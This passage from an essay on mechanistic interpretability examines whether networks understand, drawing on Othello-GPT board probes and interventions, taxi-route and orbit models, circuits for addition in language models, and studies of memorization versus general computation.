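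Even 99% accuracy can mislead if most of the board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the linear probe with a guess that ignores flipping and leaves every disc in the color it had when a player placed it. The probe recovered 92% of the difference between that guess and a perfect score, so the activations contain the results of the flips and not just a record of who moved where. The same study looked at positions after a pass. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so the network has no direct sign that the same player is moving twice in a row, yet it predicted a legal move in 98.67% of these positions, compared with 99.94% overall.

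In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) looked for evidence that didn't depend on probes. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello games. With the full set of random games, every model's next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to 2.8–6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. They then searched for a linear map to align one model's activations with another's. After alignment the similarity was often high, reaching 97.2% for Bart and Mistral, and they concluded that the models had learned the same board.

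This is weaker evidence than they suggest. The models they aligned had trained on only 20,000 games, and Bart and Mistral still chose illegal moves about a third of the time. Two models that can't reliably find a legal move can hardly share an accurate representation of the board, so the similarity must come at least partly from something else, such as how far the game has progressed. The probes are better evidence that a network represents the board.

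### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT part of a game and changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color. If the network was using this representation, it should predict the moves legal on the altered board.

They scored the result by counting mistakes. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten highest-ranked predictions and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them. Predictions made without the intervention averaged 2.68 mistakes per position when judged against the altered board. After the intervention, the average was 0.12.

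In a second set of 1,000 tests, the altered boards were ones that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is a particularly good test because no sequence of moves in the training data leads to such a board, so the network could not have stored the right answers.

The intervention worked best when Li and colleagues changed the activations in several layers. If they changed only one, the next layer could restore the disc's original color, because it still had access to information from before the change.

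Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left 0.10 mistakes per position. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which reduced the mistakes from 2.73 to 0.02. Because their method only adds a fixed list of numbers, it is less open to the objection that a complicated map can do the computing that researchers attribute to the network.

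These results meet the criterion of counterfactual robustness within the game's rules. If we change a disc's color in the network's representation of the board, the network nearly always gives the answer that would be correct for the changed board. A table of games, like LOOK-UP, would have no such representation to change.

But the network doesn't depend on a complete board for every move. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that contained the correct board with the first that contained the correct legal moves. Early in the game, the board usually appeared in an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves increasingly appeared first, and the probes also became less accurate at reading the board. The pattern remained when the team required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

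A likely reason is that few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so the network can do well with simpler clues. Even so, changing the board in positions after move 30 changed its predictions in the right way, reducing mistakes from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for choosing moves, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and later refines it using the board.

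### One rule or many

A person who knows Othello flips discs by a single rule, which they apply the same way everywhere on the board. They look along each line from the new disc, and if they find a row of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end, they flip that row.

Researchers who traced individual neurons in Othello-GPT in 2024 found one that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are full. The neuron pushes the network's representation towards B4, C4 and D4 all belonging to that player. This is often correct, because the move may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the neuron is wrong if the move trapped discs in another direction and left that row unchanged. Later layers usually correct the error. The neuron also doesn't help with the same arrangement one row down, so the network needs a separate rule there.

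Their best guess was that the network works out the board by adding up many such heuristics, although they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside them. Summing heuristics would explain why the represented color of a square often changes from layer to layer before settling.

The network's structure helps explain this approach. Which discs a move flips depends on their colors before the move, which depend on earlier flips. A person updates the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to combine information from many moves at once, and rules that are usually right may do this efficiently.

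The second half of the task, finding legal moves once the board is known, is different. A move is legal if it completes one of a fixed number of patterns. From the corner A1, a line in any of three directions can have one to six of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own, which makes 18 patterns. The whole board has 1,036. The 2024 analysis found neurons in three later layers that together detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Removing one of these neurons usually changed the probability of the corresponding move only slightly, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

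A complete list of these patterns would never give a wrong answer. It is the general rule written out case by case, and with 1,036 entries it is far shorter than a table of games. So "a bag of heuristics", as people often describe Othello-GPT, covers both guesses that can fail and exact rules that apply to only one part of the board. Neither kind of rule is a stored game or the single procedure a person would use.

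*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello to illustrate how a network can learn an internal model of both the board state and the rules. The evidence that the network models the board is excellent, but the evidence that it models the rules is much weaker if learning them means more than having enough local rules to reach the right answer.

### A map of Manhattan

Othello-GPT's training games consisted of random legal moves. People mostly choose their moves and routes with a purpose, so a network trained on human choices may learn less about the world.

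Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the starting points and destinations of real New York taxi rides to generate routes through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example contained a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". The team trained one network on the shortest routes, a second on the shortest routes after randomly varying street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

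The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all the next turns they predicted were possible, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. For new pairs of starts and destinations, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues explain why legal next moves can be poor evidence that a model is tracking anything. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, but its moves are legal more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. We may have to look many moves ahead to find out whether a system distinguishes two boards.

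They therefore designed two tests based on longer sequences. In the *compression* test, two different routes lead to the same intersection, with the same final destination. A network that tracks its location should allow the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, the routes lead to different places, and the network should identify continuations that are possible from one place but not the other.

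They also introduced detours, replacing some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones. A driver who knows the streets can find another route. The table shows the results for random detours.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
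| Shortest with varied streets | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

The compression test samples up to 30 continuations of one route and fails the pair if the network assigns too low a probability to even one turn after the other route. A low score could therefore reflect small differences in probability. The detour test doesn't have this problem. Replacing 1% of the turns reduced the first network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, although every detour left a possible way to the destination.

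Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The map for the random-walk network still contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to routes from the real map, at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan. So occasional errors on top of an otherwise correct map don't fully explain the network's mistakes.

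But this network also handled detours best, giving a valid route 97% of the time even when detours replaced half its turns. An incoherent map can evidently support a lot of correct behavior, and the networks differ more in counterfactual robustness than their maps, which are all strange, would suggest.

The same tests separate two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98% on compression and completed at least 96% of games without an illegal move at every rate of detours. The version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games (about 140,000, including those held back for testing) scored 0% on compression and completed only 5% of games legally with 10% random detours. The best probe of this version got 9.4% of squares wrong, which hinted at a weakness but would not alone have predicted so large a failure.

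A player who is trying to win never reaches most positions, so a network can predict championship moves without learning what happens in the rest. We shouldn't conclude from one version of Othello-GPT that sequence models in general learn the world behind their data, or from the other that they don't.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, had also learned Newton's deeper law of gravitation.

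They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' coordinates. On new solar systems its predictions were nearly perfect, explaining over 99.99% of the variation in position. The team then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton's law, this is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network already represented these quantities and how they combine, it should need only a few examples. The team gave it the true forces for 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

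They repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance, so it would give the same force if a planet were moved twice as far from its sun, when the real force would fall to a quarter. The same program recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

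That comparison is not entirely fair. In the main simulation a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the network could hardly have inferred that mass from the coordinates. The result for our solar system is harder to dismiss, because the team had scaled each planet's forces so that its largest force was 1, which cancels the masses and leaves only distance. So is the result from a network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. That network still produced a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

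The network's failure to recover Newton's law doesn't prove that it had no general rule. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so the network could have predicted every path using Kepler's laws, adjusted for the mass of each sun, without representing forces. But Vafa and colleagues also retrained it on 100 small sets of made-up quantities that depended on the planets' positions, velocities and masses. It often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones, which we wouldn't expect if it had an orderly representation even of positions and velocities.

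The network's counterfactual robustness depends on what we ask it to predict. It predicts the paths correctly when a new system has a heavier sun or a longer orbit, but it fails when we ask for a different quantity that Newton's law would give for the same system.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar retraining test on Othello, assigning an arbitrary label to each board and checking whether a network gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 scored by one starting from random weights. The networks tended to group boards that had the same legal moves, even when the discs were different. When the team trained Mamba, another type of network, to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with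 exactly the same legal moves as the correct one.

These results can be consistent with the interventions on Othello-GPT, despite the apparent conflict, because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Interventions show what a trained network uses to do the task it learned, while retraining shows what it uses to learn a new one. A network could represent the board accurately, use that representation to find legal moves, and still learn an unrelated task in some easier way. The retraining tests are therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent the state, but good evidence that we can't count on it to use that representation in other tasks.

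### Which claims are settled

For Othello-GPT trained on random games, the first two claims are settled. Several teams have read the board from the network's activations, and two have changed the board encoded there and obtained the right moves for the changed board. The third claim is open, but the evidence favors many local rules over a single rule. The evidence for the other cases is less complete because researchers have mostly tested those networks' behavior without intervening on their internal states.

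| Network | Represents the state? | Uses it? | Computes it by a general rule? | Correct when the situation changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | Yes | Yes, though late in the game it may also use simpler clues | Probably not | Yes, under the usual rules |
| Othello, championship games | Less accurately | Less clear | No sign of one | No, fails after a few forced moves |
| Taxi routes, shortest | The current intersection, mostly | Unknown | No sign of one | No, fails after a few detours |
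| Taxi routes, random walks | The current intersection, almost always | Unknown | Not a consistent map | Mostly |
| Orbits | Unclear | Unknown | Not Newton's law | For new orbits but not for forces |

Even in the best case, Othello-GPT, we can make only a narrow range of changes. We can change a disc in the model's representation of the board, but we know of no way to make it stop counting diagonals, because it has learned only one set of rules. *MetaOthello* varies the rules, so the same list of moves leads to different boards. This makes it possible to study rule changes.

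Othello-GPT therefore has what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, but nobody has found principled understanding in it, which would be a circuit that unites the many cases of flipping. Dr Benchmark would have little reason to care, since the network almost never makes an illegal move. Dr Decode would say that the network represents where the discs are but doesn't quite understand why they flip.

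## How language models add numbers

Most large language models can add, although nobody designs them to. Circuit analysis settled the dispute about memorization for small networks that do modular addition. Ordinary addition is a good test of whether it can do the same for a large model, because everyone agrees on the rule and each question has one right answer. But correct answers to short sums are weak evidence that a model follows the rule. There are only 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a model with billions of weights could store all their sums.

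### Tracing 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completes "36+59=". They trained transcoders on the model and drew a graph of the features that led to the answer. To find what each feature responds to, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a grid of points.

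To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the sum and computes its last digit at the same time. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92", and a path of intermediate precision helps refine the estimate. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate one for "the sum ends in 5". Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to pick the right one. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

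The feature that combines 6 and 9 works like an entry in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this step. A feature adds up a contribution from each number, say f(a) and g(b), and switches on if the total is above zero. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to switch on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If both brackets on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also switch on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore can't recognize a sum in one step, so it first uses features for particular combinations of digits or sizes. These features are similar to the table of one-digit sums that children memorize at school.

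To test the graph, the team reversed the activity of some features. Reversing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing "ends in 9" produced 91. The second result is evidence against the idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself, which would give 98 in the first case but 92 in the second. The experiments are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but not that the graph captures everything. The transcoders' imitation of Haiku's neurons had an average error of about 22%.

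### The model's account of its method

In a companion paper, also in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer it had given in this conversation and found the same features as before, working on size and last digit in parallel, rather than the column-by-column method in its reply.

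Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through adjustments to its weights that reduced its errors. Learning to add this way would not teach it to describe its own method. Similarly, a person who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 may still explain the answer by counting up in eights.

Haiku's reply correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, so it would count towards the ability to explain a fact, which is on Hills's list. It is wrong only as a description of how the model got the answer. Although this is one example from one model, it shows that a model's description of its method can't replace examining its internals.

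### Heuristics, waves and a helix

Earlier studies of arithmetic in open models reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than following an algorithm or remembering whole sums. They examined four models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For each operation, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers.

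The team plotted when each of these neurons was active. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and neurons that respond to other patterns raise it further. They matched 91% of the important neurons to a simple pattern, such as a range of results or an even first number.

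They then disabled all the neurons for one pattern at a time. On questions that fit the pattern, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other questions. When the model got a question wrong, plenty of neurons still matched the question, but they supported the right answer slightly less. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method the way the circles did in grokking.

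In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues further trained GPT-2 XL to answer questions like "Put together 15 and 93", using numbers up to 260. It got 99.7% of new questions right. They then broke down the scores it gave to possible answers into waves. When the answer is 108, as it is here, a wave with a period of 2 can raise the scores of all even numbers, and one with a period of 10 can raise the scores of all numbers ending in 8. Much longer waves raise the scores of a broad range of numbers around 108.

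Zhou and colleagues removed long or short waves (those with periods above or below about 10) from the output of the model's neurons, its attention steps, or both.

| Waves removed | Accuracy if removed from neurons | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in its neurons, GPT-2 XL typically got the last digit right but missed the sum by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in its attention, it usually missed by less than 6. The model therefore seems to handle the sum's approximate size separately from its last digit, much as Haiku does.

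These waves come partly from training on ordinary text. When the team trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on addition alone, it reached 54% accuracy. When they gave it the number representations from a model already trained on general text, and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five attempts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves into a single shape, a generalized helix. An ordinary helix is like a spiral staircase. If each turn has ten steps, the angle shows a number's last digit and the height shows its size. Their version has four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and one straight line:

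h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here h(a) is the model's activations for the number a, and C is a grid of numbers that the researchers fitted to the model.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers when it adds. The test replaced the model's activations for the first number in a sum with the activations the helix predicts for a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order didn't have this effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

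Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add by rotating these helices, using the Clock method that Nanda and colleagues proposed for small networks. Strong evidence shows that the models start with helices for a and b and produce one for a + b. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns the first two into the third, which is also the step in dispute in the small networks. The helix for the sum was less important in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. Llama got 98% of two-digit sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

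### One process or several

Nikankin and colleagues found no algorithm in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found one in the same two models. Much of the conflict disappears if both teams were describing the same neurons in different ways. A neuron that favors answers ending in 8 follows a wave with a period of 10. One that favors answers between 150 and 180 roughly indicates the answer's size, as a long wave does.

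Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons that fit both descriptions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Although it arranges the months in a circle, it does not move six places around that circle, as a small network trained on a twelve-hour clock would. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, for several similar tasks. The neurons form separate groups, one for each period.

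*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's summary of its own study, shows what the groups do. For 6 + 8, one group computes that the sum is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and a third that it ends in 4. When the researchers changed the positions on all the circles together, the model named a different month. But they had to magnify the circles to many times their normal size, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how the model normally works.

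The descriptions don't match completely. Ameisen and colleagues consider their findings broadly consistent with both the heuristics and the helix, but some important features in Haiku respond to sums that start with 9 or 95, a pattern no simple wave describes. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with wave-based formulas, they kept only about 75% of the performance they got with the neurons' real activity. Other heuristics may account for some of the missing performance.

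How much of the process consists of waves matters for the compression criterion. The helix describes a number with nine quantities, and in some layers of GPT-J those nine described the sum better than 27 chosen by a standard statistical method. A long list of unrelated heuristics would have no such short description. On present evidence, the process is more orderly than the phrase "a bag of heuristics" implies, but less well understood than the name "the Clock algorithm" implies.

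The mechanism may also depend on how good a model is at arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that attention and neurons divide the work in models that are good at arithmetic, but not in models that struggle with it. So a finding about GPT-J, which gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, may not apply to newer models.

### Longer numbers

A model that combines a last digit with an estimate of size should sometimes get the last digit right but miss the answer by 10, because its estimate was too far off. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and exactly 10 too high 28% of the time. A failure to carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and the errors were no more common in those cases.

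GPT-J reads a two-digit number as a single token. Many newer models read and write one digit at a time, starting from the left, which makes carrying harder. Someone adding on paper starts from the right and knows each carry before they need it. To write the first digit of a sum immediately, a model has to work out whether the columns to the right will produce a carry.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. There are about 10³⁰ such problems, so no model could store all the answers. Qwen3-4B got 86% of the digits right, and most errors were off by one.

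They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the totals of the columns to the right of a digit, the exact amount arriving from them is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the carry is the whole-number part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The amount arriving at the hundreds is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds column itself adds up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6.

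If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly off, the model should make mistakes mainly when Φ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found this pattern. In their best fit, the errors in the estimate are random with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which explains 80% of the variation in the error rate. Under this fit, the model would almost never get the carry wrong when Φ is 1.51, but would get it wrong about a third of the time when Φ is 1.98.

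They also used probes to read the column total and the carry from the model's activations, then calculated the digit from those. This got 87% of the digits right. Replacing the probe's carry with the true one raised that to 96%, while replacing the column total raised it only to 90.5%, so errors in reading the carry caused more of the wrong digits. In another experiment, they pushed the model's activations toward a higher or lower carry, and its answer changed by one. Borderline cases needed a smaller push. They acknowledge that they haven't traced the full circuit, but the result resembles what happens in Haiku, where the model finds part of the answer precisely and estimates the rest.

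Transformers can learn to represent a carry explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers when a space came before each digit of the answer. The model used the space to represent the carry for the next digit. According to the paper, large language models lack such a mechanism because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

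### Do partial rules add up to the rule of addition?

One argument that these models use the rule of addition systematically is that the method taught in school also consists of partial rules. A child memorizes the sums of single digits and learns when to carry and how to move from one column to the next. Few people would deny that the child is following the rule of addition just because part of the method is a memorized table. Combining a last digit with an estimate is also mathematically sound, since only one number with a given last digit can be less than 5 away from the estimate.

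The model also reuses these parts in different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's feature for 6 plus 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements, in a column of costs and in academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. The model can work out that volume's year by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This reuse distinguishes the model from a phrase book, which has no such shared parts. It also counts against the worry, raised by Kumar and colleagues' example of pencils and chickens, that models use unrelated methods for different things.

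The case against understanding is that the rule of addition works for numbers of any length, whereas an estimate has limited precision. Some of the partial rules also have gaps, since Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that don't respond to some of the sums that fit their pattern. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered every question about months correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of all questions with sums up to 96. The errors may come from converting large sums back to months rather than from the addition, but someone who had grasped the rule wouldn't have this much trouble with sums above 12.

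*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. Llama 3 8B gets about 99% of three-digit sums right. Yan edited its answers by changing its activations in a direction that represents a particular digit, for example turning 423 into 453 by changing the tens digit from 2 to 5. A direction found using answers in one range of hundreds generally failed in another, so the model doesn't always represent a 5 in the tens place the same way. But the directions for different hundreds were related by a rotation, and the edits mostly worked once Yan applied it. We wouldn't expect this regularity from a collection of unrelated rules.

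People also make mistakes on long sums, so where a model's mistakes occur matters more than the fact that it makes them. Someone who carries from right to left never estimates Φ, so a Φ of 1.98 should be no harder for them than one of 1.51. The model's errors cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, because the model makes an estimate where the school method has an exact step. This differs both from a person's slip in applying a rule and from Kripke's quus, which switches to another answer at a fixed point, whereas the model's method becomes unreliable gradually.

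Beckmann and Queloz think that models can have principled understanding even if they differ from people in how they use several mechanisms in parallel. That seems right for short sums, where the mechanisms together nearly always give the correct answer. It is harder to accept for long sums, because the models follow a rule for adding digits within a column but only approximate the rule that connects the columns.

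In all these experiments, the models had to answer immediately. A model that writes out each column and carry first can use that text as a person uses paper, so it doesn't have to estimate the carry from the columns to the right.

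## Memorized and general computation inside one language model

A language model can use the same set of weights to work out 36 + 59 and to recite a page of a novel. Researchers have tried to separate the weights a model uses for recall from those it uses for general computation. If they succeed, they can remove one kind and see which abilities remain.

### Weights that many inputs share

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted a model's weights by the *curvature* of its loss. A direction specifies which weights change and in what proportions. The loss is sharply curved in directions where a small change raises it steeply, and flat in directions where a small change barely affects it.

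For a single memorized passage, the loss curves very sharply in some directions, because a small change to the weights is enough to stop the model from reproducing the exact words. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look flat when the curvature is averaged over many passages. Suppose that, across 1,000 passages, one direction has a curvature of 1 for every passage, while another has a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and zero for the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.1. Averaging therefore picks out the weights that many inputs share and leaves those used for single cases in the flat directions.

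A large model has far too many directions to measure one by one, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. It splits each grid of weights into components, each of which responds to one pattern of incoming activations and produces one pattern of output:

curvature of a component ≈ μ × λ

Here μ measures how strongly the incoming pattern occurs on average, and λ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. A component scores low if its input is rare or its output has little effect on the loss. The team kept the highest-scoring components and set the rest to zero.

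They tested the method on an image network trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures, a milder version of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Before the edit, the network gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of those pictures. Afterwards it did so for only 3.5% and gave the true label for 66.5%, although training had never paired those pictures with their true labels. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network could evidently recognize most of the mislabeled pictures before the edit, but the memorized labels overrode its general computation.

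The team then edited three late layers of the language model OLMo-2 7B. They gave it the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorized and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 48. It had done this for nearly every passage before the edit, but afterwards it did so for 3.4%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its effect on other tasks varied widely:

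| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still find an answer in a text and report it, so it did worse on questions from memory mainly because it had lost the facts themselves.

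Arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues say that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or may calculate with precise components that few inputs use. Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding a 6 to a 9 shows why the second explanation is plausible. Most text never involves that combination of digits, so a component for it would probably have low average curvature whether it stored an answer or helped to calculate one.

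Memorized facts can also be mistaken for general computation. After the edit, OLMo-2 was nearly as good as before at naming countries' largest cities, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. A model has to memorize both kinds of fact, but largest cities come up much more often, so the weights that store them probably look more like weights that many inputs share. Curvature therefore measures how widely a model uses a component, which is related to, but different from, whether the component stores answers.

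### How much a model can store

Knowing how much a model can store helps show which of its abilities could depend on storage. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings, which no rule can predict. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so it took 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total, to write down. They calculated how many bits each string would take with the model's help and counted the reduction as memorization.

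The total saving rose with the number of strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights can hold about 5,100 of these strings. Doubling the number of bits used for each weight raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision wasn't used to memorize strings.

Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits in another family of transformers. The exact number depends on the model and how it is trained. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at the highest estimate, 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold only about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. This rules out the popular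 idea that a model like this contains a copy of most of its training text. But 29 billion bits is 3.6 gigabytes, enough for several thousand novels, which fits the finding by Cooper and colleagues that a model can hold nearly all of one book and very little of most others.

When Morris and colleagues measured memorization of real text, they also had to account for what a model could work out without having memorized it. If a training document gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a model that produces all 31 digits may have calculated them. They therefore counted only the information a model had about a passage beyond what a reference model, trained on much more text, could supply.

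Researchers removed duplicate passages and trained models on different amounts of text. Models trained on little text mostly memorized it. When the text exceeded what a model could store, the model memorized less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. With enough training text, the models completed passages they had trained on no more often than passages they had never seen. A short exact continuation is therefore not always evidence of recall, though extracting a whole novel still is.

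### When memorization forms

Small networks that learn modular addition usually memorize first and generalize later. Morris and colleagues found a pattern that looks similar, but mostly by comparing models trained on different amounts of text rather than by following one model through training.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed the Pythia models through training. They counted a passage as memorized if the finished model, given 32 tokens, continued with exactly the next 32. In the billion-weight version, much of this memorization formed early. After 10,000 steps, about 7% of the way through training, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would eventually memorize, almost twice the share for comparison passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled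 off at about the same time. So this model learned to recite particular passages while it was learning the general patterns of English.

Eichin and colleagues also found out why some passages need repetition. For passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, learning from other text kept changing the weights in ways that made the model forget them, and each new appearance reversed the forgetting. Other text had little effect on memorized passages that appeared five times or fewer, so the model could keep them without much repetition.

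To check that the weights they had found mattered, Eichin and colleagues set less than 0.01% of the model's weights to zero. The model stopped reciting the passages, and its predictions for other text changed very little. In the smaller models, disabling a single attention component was enough to stop recitation. The zeroed weights were mostly in early layers, whereas Merullo and colleagues stopped recitation in OLMo-2 by editing late ones. Both results make sense if recitation depends on a chain of steps and disrupting any one of them stops it. In that case, neither experiment shows where the text is stored. Eichin and colleagues also tested only 64 memorized passages for each model, and it isn't clear what else the model lost.

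### Facts that a model has but can't use

Storing a fact doesn't guarantee that a model can reason with it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught language models new facts by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further. For example, they taught the models that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos. Across six models and two subjects, the models recalled 97–100% of the separate facts but correctly answered only 5–18% of the questions that required combining two facts.

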